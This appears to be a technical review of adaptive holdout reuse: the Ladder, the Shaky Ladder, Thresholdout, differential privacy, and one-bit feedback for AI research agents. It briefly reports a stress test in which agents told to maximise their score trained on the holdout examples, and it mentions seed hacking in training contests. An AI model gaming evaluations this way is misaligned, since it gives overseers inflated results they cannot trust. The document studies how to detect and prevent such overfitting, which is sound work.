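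Their preregistered runs also cast doubt on how much a better acceptance rule improves the final model. They tried a Bayesian rule that discounts measured gains and another that chooses a winner on half the questions and confirms it on the other half. Over whole runs, neither did better than accepting any measured improvement. This may be because the current best usually scored well partly by luck on these particular questions. A new candidate without the same luck must be enough better to offset it, so even the simplest rule in effect requires a margin of improvement. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. Reported scores were more inflated when the question set was smaller. Under the simplest rule, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These rules changed only which rewrites the program kept, so the study does not test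 the Ladder's other function of hiding scores from the agent.

### Two experiments with the parameter-free version

Blum and Hardt simulated the boosting attack on leaderboards that scored submissions against 4,000 random labels. They compared the parameter-free Ladder with two leaderboards that report every score, one rounded to 0.00001 and the other to 1/√4,000, or about 1.6 percentage points.

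Because the Ladder gives no information about most submissions, the attacker combined only the lists that set a new record, instead of all those that scored above 50%. The final list's score on the Ladder was too high, but by no more than the luckiest random list's would be, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists. Both leaderboards that reported every score showed a larger bias, so rounding to 1.6 points was not enough to stop the attack.

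The Ladder held up because new records become rare as more lists are submitted. Only about seven of 1,000 random lists would set a new record even with no margin, and a majority vote among seven lists gains very little. The number of records grows as log k for k lists, which keeps the bias at order √(log k/n).

The second experiment tested how the Ladder would have changed the rankings in a real competition. Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction challenge had 200 teams and 12,000 test examples, with 3,600 used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions through the parameter-free Ladder. In the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and fifth to seventh changed order on the public one. These changes were too small to be statistically significant. Even the top public submission differed significantly from only two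 of the next nine on the private data, after a correction for multiple tests.

The competition had shown little overfitting. Losses were slightly higher on the public leaderboard than on the private one, probably because the public part happened to contain more hard examples. The experiment therefore shows that the Ladder does little harm to a final ranking, but it cannot show a benefit. It also doesn't measure how the Ladder would have affected the contestants, who had seen all their Kaggle scores when they decided what to submit next. With the Ladder, they would have had less information for some of those decisions and might have submitted different models.

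Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why ordinary use of a holdout often causes so little overfitting. An analyst who checks only whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder. Some research agents do nearly the same when they keep or revert each change. But an agent that logs every exact score and rereads the log before each experiment uses much more information than the Ladder would release.

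### The Shaky Ladder

The original Ladder is deterministic. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, showed that randomness can improve the worst-case error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison with the record and each score it reports.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can change the probabilities of the mechanism's answers, and this limit is called the privacy loss. The sparse vector technique counts privacy loss only for improvements, so failed submissions add almost nothing to the total. The total privacy loss and the largest possible overfitting gap both grow as √B, where B is the number of improvements.

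The new rate can be derived by ignoring constants and logarithms. The step size η must be at least as large as the noise, or the noise would produce false improvements. Noise of size η gives a privacy loss of about 1/(ηn) per improvement. There are about 1/η improvements, and the total loss grows with the square root of their number, so it is √(1/η)/(ηn), or 1/(n·η^1.5). Setting this equal to η gives η^2.5 = 1/n, and therefore η = n^(−0.4). For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is 2.7 percentage points, n^(−0.4) is 1.3, and n^(−1/2), the rate in the lower bound, is 0.4.

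These figures make the method look more accurate than the proof guarantees, because the constants in the proof are large. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 queries and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's settings require a step of about 28 percentage points, and the resulting limit on the error is above 100 points. Hardt acknowledges that the settings are chosen to prove the theorem and may not suit practical use. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the effect of a boosting attack. That is 1.3 points for 50,000 examples and 4.2 points for 5,000.

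Some noise is necessary to beat the original rate. Hardt calls a mechanism faithful if the loss it reports with each improvement is probably very close to the empirical loss. Both earlier Ladders are faithful. An attacker who knows some easy labels can hold back correct answers and release a few at a time, so that successive random lists keep beating the best score so far. This produces about 1/η informative answers, and a majority vote then gains about √(1/(ηn)). The gain is smaller than η only if η is at least n^(−1/3), so no faithful mechanism can guarantee a better rate.

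Hardt also explains why it would be hard to improve on n^(−0.4). Suppose an analyst wants to know the average of some quantity over the population but can only query a leaderboard. The analyst submits a series of artificial models, whose loss is half the unknown quantity plus a known amount that gets slightly smaller each time. When the leaderboard reports an improvement, the analyst subtracts the known amount and recovers the average. The next question starts from the new record. With this method, an analyst can use a leaderboard with error α/2 to answer about 1/(3α) arbitrary adaptive questions, each with an error of at most α.

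The best general method known in 2017 answered k adaptive questions with an error of about k^(1/4)/√n. For n^0.4 questions, that is n^(−0.4), the same rate as the Shaky Ladder's. A leaderboard with a better rate would therefore also give a better method for answering arbitrary questions, which researchers had sought for years. Hardt nevertheless conjectured that the best possible rate for leaderboards is n^(−1/2), partly because a little noise stopped the attack in simulations.

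### Record rules in training contests

Several public contests use rules that resemble the Ladder, and AI agents now take part in them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of those records credit an AI agent. By May 2026 the improvements had become very small. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds.

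Training is random, so the same program reaches a slightly different loss each time. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, therefore require enough runs to show, with p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most the target of 3.28. This requirement does not set a minimum gain in speed.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, held in spring 2026, came closer to the Ladder. Entrants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a language model that fit in 16 megabytes. According to Mintlify's *record submissions*, a guide to the rules, a new record had to improve the validation loss by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and entrants had to show with p < 0.01 that they had achieved this margin. Changes that only made the code faster were exempt from the statistical test. Searching for lucky random seeds could lead to disqualification.

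Runpod, a contest partner, advised in *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* that three runs were usually enough. With an ordinary one-sided t-test, three runs reach p < 0.01 only if their average clears the required margin by about four times the standard deviation of a single run. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) counted 61 verified leaderboard entries in *Parameter Golf*, which together reduced the loss from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. The average improvement was just under 0.003 bits per byte per entry, so most progress came in steps not much larger than the noise.

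These rules control which results become records, but they do not limit access to held-out data. The Parameter Golf score came from a fixed, public validation set, and entrants could run the evaluation themselves as often as they liked. An agent could see every small change in its score, even one too small for a record, so the counting proof for the Ladder does not apply. More runs don't reduce overfitting to the validation set either, because they average out luck in training but all use the same validation examples. OpenAI reported in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that it had independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. This ruled out lucky training runs but not adaptation to the validation set.

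The significance level also applies to a single attempt. If an agent tests 300 programs whose true mean loss is exactly at the speedrun's limit, about three will pass at p < 0.01 by chance, and the agent can submit only those. As METR notes, the public record does not show the failures. Most Parameter Golf entrants mentioned using coding agents, which make it easy to run many attempts. The speedrun's separate optimiser contest has a similar safeguard. Prime Intellect, which ran agents on it, says results must exceed a statistical noise floor to prevent seed hacking.

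Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, measured what happens without a margin. They trained a small language model with two programs that differed only in a variable's name, ran each once and accepted the second if it scored better. They accepted it in 8 of 20 trials; in theory, this should happen half the time. In a simulated contest, they averaged three runs of each program and required a margin of one standard error, but a useless change still passed 16% of the time, about the same rate as in the parameter-free Ladder's test.

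Accepted changes also look better than they are. In one simulation by Zanolini and Le, the measured gains of accepted changes added up to more than twice the true gains. They propose using one set of runs to decide whether to accept a change and another to measure its gain. This removes the bias from lucky training runs, but if both sets are scored on the same holdout, the bias from a lucky choice of examples remains.

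## One-bit feedback for research agents

The rules of these training contests let agents see every score. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues instead put a version of the Ladder between AI research agents and the queried holdout, so that the agents learned only whether each model was an improvement. They compared these agents with others that saw full scores.

### Two budgets in place of a step size

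The original Ladder requires a margin of improvement and then reports a score. The one-bit version does neither. Before the search, the operator fixes a query budget of 50 and an improvement budget of 7. For each model the agent submits, the mechanism does the following:

1. Compute the model's score on the queried holdout.
2. If it beats the best score so far by any amount, save the model as the new best and answer "improved".
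3. Otherwise, answer "not improved".
4. Stop after 50 answers or the seventh "improved", whichever comes first.

The improvement budget limits the number of new records directly, as the step size did in the original Ladder. But without a margin, a lucky gain of a hundredth of a point uses as much of the budget as a real gain of ten points.

### Counting where the improvements can fall

Write the agent's answers as a row of 50 digits, with 1 for "improved" and 0 for "not improved". The model that sets the *j*th improvement depends only on the answers before it, so we can fill the rest of the row with zeros. The row then starts with a 1, because the first model always counts as an improvement, and has *j* − 1 further 1s somewhere in the other 49 places. The number of such rows is

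N_j = C(49, *j* − 1)

where C(49, *j* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 places out of 49.

As in the general argument about transcripts, each row determines one model, so the union bound applies to a fixed list of N_j models. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% failure probability equally among the seven possible improvements, so that δ_j = 0.05/7. With probability at least 95%, the score at every improvement is then within

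ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

of the model's true accuracy. For the seventh improvement and 5,000 examples, N_j is 13,983,816 and the logarithm is 22.1. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 4.7 percentage points.

| Improvement | Possible rows | Half-width with 5,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
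| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The agent chose its first model before it had any feedback, so there is only one row. The half-width is still larger than the 1.9 points for a single model because the first improvement gets only a seventh of the failure probability. Counting all rows with up to seven improvements together would give a half-width of 4.7 points at every stage.

The operator must fix both budgets before the search. Suppose a search with these budgets ends early, after 20 queries and three improvements. The operator can still use the original half-widths, since they hold for all improvements at once. Redoing the calculation with budgets of 20 and 3 would shrink the half-width at the third improvement from 3.6 points to 3.2, but the union bound would not justify the smaller figure. With a different sample of holdout examples, the search might have lasted 35 queries,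 and the operator would have used a different list of rows. The bound would have to cover every list the operator might have chosen. The same problem arises if the operator raises the improvement budget because the agent is still making progress.

### Results on eight datasets

The agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus, working in the usual keep-or-revert loop with instructions to run at least 15 experiments. Five of the tasks were classification: predicting income from census records, predicting a label from synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and recognising images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were training a diffusion model to generate images, training a language model, and training a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

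Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with full scores and three times with one-bit answers. On the sealed test set for each of the eight datasets, agents given one-bit answers matched or slightly outperformed those given full scores.

The guarantee requires losses between 0 and 1, so it covers only the classification tasks. For each of these tasks, the table shows the final model from a one-bit search. The last column uses the tighter alternative to Hoeffding's inequality, which helps most when accuracy is far from 50%.

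| Task | Examples in queried holdout | Improvements | Final accuracy (%) | Half-width from Hoeffding (points) | Tighter half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.86 | 2.35 | 2.07 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.90 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| SST-2 | 20,000 | 4 | 94.26 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.00 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.94 | 4.70 | 2.50 |

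The tighter intervals are asymmetric, and the table gives the width of the wider side. For CIFAR-10, the interval runs from 2.5 points below the measured accuracy to 2.0 points above it, or from 91.4% to 95.9%.

Scores on the queried holdout and the sealed test set differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. For models as accurate as the final ones, the random split of examples produces a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points in that difference. A gap of 1.9 points would therefore suggest some overfitting, unless it came from an early, less accurate model, for which the split causes more variation.

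### The description-length explanation

One-bit answers limit what an agent can learn from the holdout. But the agents that received scores did not visibly overfit either, even though they had no such limit. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the strategies the agents found.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) introduced this idea to explain why years of reuse had done so little damage to public test sets. If a model can be described in k bits, it is one of at most 2ᵏ models, and a union bound over them limits its overfitting gap to order √(k/n). This is the earlier counting argument applied to descriptions instead of transcripts. The number of scores the developer saw doesn't matter as long as the final model's description is short.

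The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. The developer must tell this referee enough to reproduce the result. For ImageNet's 2012 test set, the developer can simply write "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an older technique. Batch normalisation, a method for rescaling signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it did well on such test sets, so the developer must spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

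By this count, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how one encodes English and whether the referee already knows the recipe for AlexNet, an earlier network. ResNet-152 gets 4.49% of 50,000 ImageNet images wrong when allowed five guesses per image. Under the bound, its true error is at most 7.4% with the shortest description and 9.5% with the longest.

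### Reproducing a strategy from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on the agents that received scores, which ran for up to several hundred iterations per task. For each model that set a new best score, a second agent read the full research log and compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent, the reproducer, received only the prompt and the training data and could not query the holdout.

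The reproducer passed if its score on the queried holdout was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the original model's. It passed for 38 of 41 models at both prompt lengths. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Some prompts were in plain English, such as the name of a pretrained language model with a few training settings, but the prompt for the language-modelling task was in a dense private shorthand.

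A tolerance of 5% is generous on tasks where models already score well with an empty prompt. On SST-2, when a model scores 94%, the reproducer needs only about 89.5% to pass. Reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91.1% on sealed data, so they would probably have passed without a strategy. The same holds for the census task, where an empty prompt gave 79.2% and the pass mark for the best models was about 78%. Those two tasks account for eight of the 38 passes. The gene-expression task is more convincing, because an empty prompt gave only 62% and the best models reached about 75%.

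The formal guarantee from a short prompt is also much weaker than the one from one-bit answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can carry about 530 bits, and for 5,000 examples the union bound allows a gap of 19 points. The transcript of a one-bit search that ends at the seventh improvement takes about 24 bits. The guarantee for the prompt also covers only the reproducer's model. The original model scored about the same, which is evidence of a simple strategy, but the theorem does not extend to the original model.

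### The stress test

The compression test would be useless if short prompts could reproduce every result, including overfitted ones. Bertran and colleagues therefore also applied it to the runs mentioned earlier, in which agents had the holdout examples and were told to maximise their score by any means. On several tasks, the researchers also made the holdout much smaller. For CIFAR-10, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

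The agents trained on the holdout. Some fine-tuned a finished model on its examples, others mixed them into the training data, and some switched to training only on them. A reproducer with a 128-token prompt fell more than 5% short of the original score for all 38 models that had overfit by more than 10%, and for 6 of the other 64.

This shows that the test catches gross cheating. A reproducer cannot train on examples it doesn't have, so it scores about as well as the original strategy does on new data, and a gap above 10% nearly always leaves it more than 5% behind. The test would miss milder adaptation, such as an agent gaining two points by gradually fitting the holdout, because the reproducer would still pass.

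### Leakage through pretraining

Neither the one-bit guarantee nor the compression argument covers a language model that saw the holdout during pretraining. Most of the holdouts in these experiments were random halves of well-known public evaluation sets, and Claude's training data may have included the examples or their labels.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the agents relied on memorised data. The agents improved over many experiments instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the prompt was too short. Both observations are evidence against the agents having memorised a finished solution or being able to recall the labels at will. They are weaker evidence against the agents using general knowledge of what works on CIFAR-10, which they have because thousands of published papers tested their methods on the same 10,000 images.

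Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee, a modern language model understands "ResNet" in a couple of tokens, and part of what it knows about ResNets comes from their scores on these test sets. The sealed half cannot reveal this kind of overfitting because it comes from the same public set as the queried half, so scores on it would be inflated just as much. The earlier studies that collected new test images suggest the effect is small. The synthetic gene-expression data avoid the problem, and there too the agents given one bit of feedback did about as well as those given scores. Bertran and colleagues forbade agents from using pretrained networks on ImageNet for a similar reason, and they suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

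### How demanding the test was

Three runs per condition can reveal a large loss from one-bit feedback but not a small one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs and found a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. At that level, detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, the smallest difference that three runs can detect with that probability is about 3.4 points. Research agents' scores may vary more or less than this, depending on the task. Agreement on all eight datasets makes a large, general loss unlikely, but a loss of about a point on any one of them is still possible.

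The tasks also suited one-bit answers. An agent's first models had accuracies of about 57% on gene expression, 78% on census income and 90.5% on SST-2. Between these and the final models in the table, each improvement added an average of 2.9, 0.6 and 1.3 points, respectively. On holdouts this large, a score has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so a typical improvement was three to ten times the standard deviation. An answer of "improved" therefore nearly always meant a better model. On a holdout of 500 examples, the average improvement on the census task would be a third of the standard deviation.

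Four of the five classification searches in the table stopped because they reached their budget of seven improvements. They were still finding better models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the later stage of a search, when improvements are rare and small.

### Small gains late in a search

Suppose an old and a new model differ in correctness on 4% of 5,000 holdout examples, and the new one is truly better by 0.1 points. The measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the mechanism returns "improved" about 64% of the time. If the new model is worse by 0.1 points, the mechanism still returns "improved" about 36% of the time. A full score contains the same noise, but it shows the agent that the result was close.

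In the log of rejected rewrites from Srikanth and colleagues, several proposals scored 0.004 to 0.007 below the best agent so far, which is within the variation between runs. Others scored about 0.08 below it. With one-bit answers, the outer agent would have received "not improved" for all of them and could not have distinguished a near miss from a clear failure.

Such near ties may be common in long searches. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examined, almost every serious candidate's overall score was within noise of the baseline, so choosing among them took additional tests. *FML-bench* (2026) warns that a rule that keeps any gain may accept marginal gains caused by noise. Its agent ignores gains below a threshold when it judges whether a search has stalled. The one-bit Ladder has no such threshold, so lucky results could use up the improvement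 budget when a search is making little real progress.

### A longer test with a stricter rule

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied yes-or-no feedback over 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each holdout size. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The only feedback to the language model was whether the mechanism had accepted a change and, if so, which one. The paper's method, REUSE, accepts a change only if it passes a paired test against the current classifier. It guarantees with 95% probability that all the changes accepted in a run are real improvements. Bertran and colleagues' mechanism does not guarantee this, because its intervals for successive improvements often overlap.

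REUSE also needs no fixed budgets. It divides the 5% failure probability in advance among all possible rounds, numbers of accepted changes and sequences of answers, so the test gets stricter as the search goes on. For example, with a holdout of 2,000 examples, one candidate per round, and two models that differ on 80 examples, the new model must win at least 52 of the 80 in the first round. In round 200, after one accepted change, it must win at least 67. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, some such tightening is necessary against a proposer that tries to fool the test.

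They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no gain on them. The other rules in the table gave the proposer full scores.

| Rule for accepting a change | True gain with 2,000 examples (points) | Changes accepted | False ones | True gain with 10,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 7.04 ± 0.08 | 390 | 75 | 7.19 ± 0.06 |
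| Test at the 5% level for each candidate | 6.45 ± 0.19 | 193 | 4 | 7.23 ± 0.02 |
| The same test, corrected for 1,600 candidates | 2.35 ± 0.37 | 38 | 0 | 6.90 ± 0.12 |
| REUSE (yes-or-no feedback) | 7.02 ± 0.26 | 97 | 0 | 7.19 ± 0.13 |

With 2,000 examples, when any measured gain was enough to accept a change, nearly a fifth of the accepted changes were false, yet the final models were as good as REUSE's. The holdout overstated the models' gain by only 0.4 points, even though the proposer could see up to 1,600 scores. The boosting attack would gain about 20 points with that many queries.

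The averages are equal, but the individual results differ. Four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 examples gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, and the other 26 averaged 6.5. None of the runs that accepted every measured gain improved by more than 7.4 points. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the averages would have had a standard error of about 0.9 points.

The proposer in REUSE also saw full scores on a separate development set of 20,000 examples in every round. It consulted the holdout only when a candidate had done clearly better on the development set, which happened about four times per run in a follow-up with 2,000 examples. Most of the search signal therefore came from the development set. When Sun and colleagues instead tested the best candidate on the holdout in every round, the mechanism accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs with 2,000 examples, and 100 with 10,000.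 All were real improvements, but there were far fewer than with occasional checks.

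## Adding noise to scores: differential privacy and the reusable holdout

A yes-or-no answer protects a holdout because it reveals little information. An operator can also protect the holdout by adding random noise to a numerical score. If the noise hides the effect of any single holdout example, the agent learns roughly how accurate its model is but very little about individual examples.

### Differential privacy

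Computer scientists developed differential privacy to let analysts study a database without learning about any one person in it. The overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, gives the definition. A randomised mechanism M is ε-differentially private if

Pr{ M(S) ∈ O } ≤ e^ε · Pr{ M(S′) ∈ O }

for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of possible outputs. The number ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0, the output doesn't depend on the data at all. At ε = 0.1, replacing one example can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is 1.105. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which permits rare exceptions.

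Anything an agent computes from a differentially private answer is equally private, as long as the agent has no other access to the data. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues use this property to treat the mechanism and the agent as a single private algorithm that takes a holdout as input and outputs a model. Their proof therefore needs no assumptions about how the agent chooses its experiments. However, each further answer adds to the total privacy loss.

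### Why a private search cannot overfit much

If an agent's whole search has a privacy loss of 0.03, its final model's holdout score is on average at most about 3 percentage points too high. This follows from comparing the search with a second run in which one holdout image is replaced by a new image from the same source. The second run never uses the original image, so its final model classifies that image correctly with a probability equal to the model's average true accuracy. By the definition of differential privacy, the first run is at most e^0.03, or about 1.03, times as likely to produce a model that classifies the image correctly. The same holds for every image in the holdout, so the average holdout score is at most about 1.03 times the average true accuracy.

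This argument limits only the average gap. For the gap in a single search, Dwork and colleagues prove that

Pr{ |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε } ≤ 6 exp(−ε²n)

where ε is both the total privacy loss and the size of the gap. With 5,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is 3.1 points for a search with a privacy loss of 0.031. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.9 points for one model chosen without any look at the holdout, so a private search gets almost the same guarantee. The difficulty is to keep the privacy loss that low.

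### Laplace noise on an accuracy score

The simplest private mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Replacing one of n examples changes an accuracy by at most 1/n, which changes the density of the noisy score by a factor of at most exp(1/(bn)). A scale of b = 1/(εn) therefore gives a privacy loss of ε.

For n = 5,000 and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Half of the noisy scores fall within 0.14 points of the exact score, and 95% fall within 0.6 points. If a model classifies 93.94% of the holdout correctly, the agent might see 93.7% or 94.1%. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, slightly less than the 0.34 points from randomly sampling 5,000 examples.

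A single score can therefore be made private with little noise, but a search needs many scores. If the operator divides a total privacy loss of 0.031 equally among 50 answers, each answer needs noise with a scale of 32 points, which makes it useless. More careful accounting lets the total privacy loss grow with the square root of the number of answers, but even then 5,000 examples are too few. Repeat submissions must also count against the agent's budget, because otherwise it could submit the same model 100 times and average the noise away.

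### Thresholdout

An agent can compute its training scores itself, so it needs the holdout mainly to find out when those scores are misleading. Thresholdout, the best-known version of Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, therefore returns a holdout score only when it disagrees with the training score.

Before the search, the operator chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold. For each model the agent submits, Thresholdout does the following:

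1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the model's scores on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Draw new noise of scale 4σ and add it to the noisy threshold for this comparison.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the result, return the training score.
5. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.

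Here is an invented run with T = 4 points, σ = 0.2 points and a budget of 10. The agent sees the answer and can compute the training score itself.

| Submission | Training score (%) | Holdout score (%) | Difference | Threshold with noise | Answer (%) | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 91.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 92.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 92.1 | 9 |
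| 4 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 92.0 | 9 |

The agent learns only that its training scores are roughly right from the answers to submissions 1, 2 and 4. Each of these answers gives it one bit, since it already had the scores. It learns more from the answer to submission 3, which shows that the model has overfit the training data and that its accuracy on new data is around 92%. If a submission were refused, the agent would learn that its models had used up the budget.

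These answers are good for catching a bad model but rank similar models poorly. Submission 2 has the best answer of the four submissions but the lowest holdout score.

### What the budget pays for

Thresholdout deducts nothing from the budget when it answers with the training score, however many such answers the agent requests. Like the Shaky Ladder, it relies on the sparse vector technique, a standard differential privacy tool for finding the few queries in a long series whose answers exceed a threshold.

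Take a run of submissions in which all the differences fall below the noisy threshold except the last. Replacing one holdout example changes each difference by at most 1/n. If the noise in the threshold happened to be higher by 1/n, every comparison that came out "below" would still do so. One shift covers the whole run, no matter how long it is. Since that noise has a scale of 2σ, the shift costs a privacy loss of 1/(2σn). The last comparison must still come out "above", which takes a shift of up to 2/n in its own noise of scale 4σ and costs another 1/(2σn). Releasing the noisy holdout score costs 1/(σn). Each unit of the budget therefore costs 2/(σn), and the total privacy loss is at most

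2B/(σn)

If the looser definition with δ is acceptable, the total grows with √B instead, though with larger constants.

For the run in the table and a holdout of 5,000 examples, the formula gives a privacy loss of 2, which is far too high to guarantee anything. The full theorem sets σ much lower than the allowed error, so that noise rarely spoils an answer, but it needs more data to compensate. To answer 200 queries to within 10 points with 95% probability, it requires about 1.5 million holdout examples per unit of budget. An operator could instead answer each query on about 450 fresh examples, or 90,000 in total.

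The theorem is attractive because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the agent can make exponentially many queries as long as few of its models overfit the training data. But modern neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Each submission of a model with 100% training accuracy and 94% holdout accuracy would use up a unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't require the first score to come from the training set. An operator could use a separate development set, as Sun and colleagues did with REUSE, and use Thresholdout to check the development scores.

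The same paper describes SparseValidate, which uses no noise and answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout. It has the same two budgets and the same kind of guarantee as Bertran and colleagues' one-bit mechanism. Google Research recommended the Ladder over the reusable holdout for leaderboards because the Ladder gives better accuracy.

### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a task with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout. A simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets, and kept the attribute only if the two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then took up to 500 of the kept attributes, choosing those with the strongest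 training correlations, and built a classifier that gave them equal weight, adding those with positive correlations and subtracting those with negative ones.

Every classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on this task, but with an ordinary holdout and 500 attributes, the analyst measured over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The standard deviation over 100 repetitions of the experiment was below half a percentage point.

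A simple calculation gives about the same figure. By chance, about 3,170 attributes pass the test on the training set, and about 500 of those also pass on the holdout. Their average holdout correlation is about 0.015, which is negligible for one attribute, but the sum of all 500 predicts the holdout labels correctly about 63% of the time, much as in the boosting attack. The overfitting came from checking each attribute on the holdout, which the analyst did to avoid overfitting.

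With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfit to the holdout. The threshold was 0.04, but an attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation. The holdout therefore had almost no influence on which attributes the analyst chose, and it could still show whether the final classifier had overfit to the training data. When the training and holdout accuracies were within 0.04, the accuracy Thresholdout reported could be off by as much as 0.04.

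In a second version, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real correlation with the label, and a classifier using exactly those 20 would have been about 61% accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. Both experiments used Gaussian noise, and less of it than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work at this scale but not that its guarantee applies.

### From n queries to n²

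Thresholdout helps only if most training scores are roughly right. An operator can answer every adaptive query with a fresh estimate by either splitting the held-out data or adding noise to scores on all of it.

Splitting n held-out examples evenly among k queries gives each score an error of about √(k/n), so a fixed error α allows about α²n queries. Adding noise of scale α to every score causes a privacy loss of 1/(αn) per score, or about √k/(αn) in total. This total must stay below α for the scores to stay accurate, which allows about α⁴n² queries. Dwork and colleagues proved the first result of this kind, with somewhat worse dependence on α. Doubling the data doubles the number of queries allowed with splitting and quadruples it with noise.

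They also found a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time grows with the number of possible examples. There are 2^24,576 possible images in CIFAR-10's format.

In general, no efficient mechanism can accurately answer many more than n² queries from n samples. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) set the limit at about n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to about n², which matches what simple noise achieves.

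Their proof uses a method for catching film pirates. A company gives each subscriber a copy with different hidden marks. When pirates combine their copies and publish the result, the company can gradually identify them from the marks. In the proof, the possible examples are the subscribers and the examples in the holdout are the pirates. Each of the analyst's queries assigns a value to every possible example, and encryption lets the mechanism read only the values for the examples it holds. To answer accurately, the mechanism has to rely on those values, so its answers correlate with them. After about n² queries, the analyst has identified nearly the whole holdout and can construct a query for which the holdout is unrepresentative.

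The theorem assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. It also requires examples to have so many attributes that nobody could list every possible example. If each example has about n² attributes, the limit holds even for a mechanism with unlimited computing power.

The analyst in the proof also knows the distribution that the data come from. A research agent that knew this would not need a holdout, so the theorem limits what an operator can guarantee but does not show when an ordinary agent will overfit. Like the Ladder, Thresholdout avoids this limit because it does not have to answer every query accurately. It stops answering when its budget runs out.

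### When noise beats splitting

Constants and logarithms matter a great deal when comparing noise with splitting. Without them, noise would beat splitting from about 100 examples for an error of 10 points. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) combined the best available proof techniques to get a tighter guarantee for Gaussian noise, and concluded that noise beats splitting only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large.

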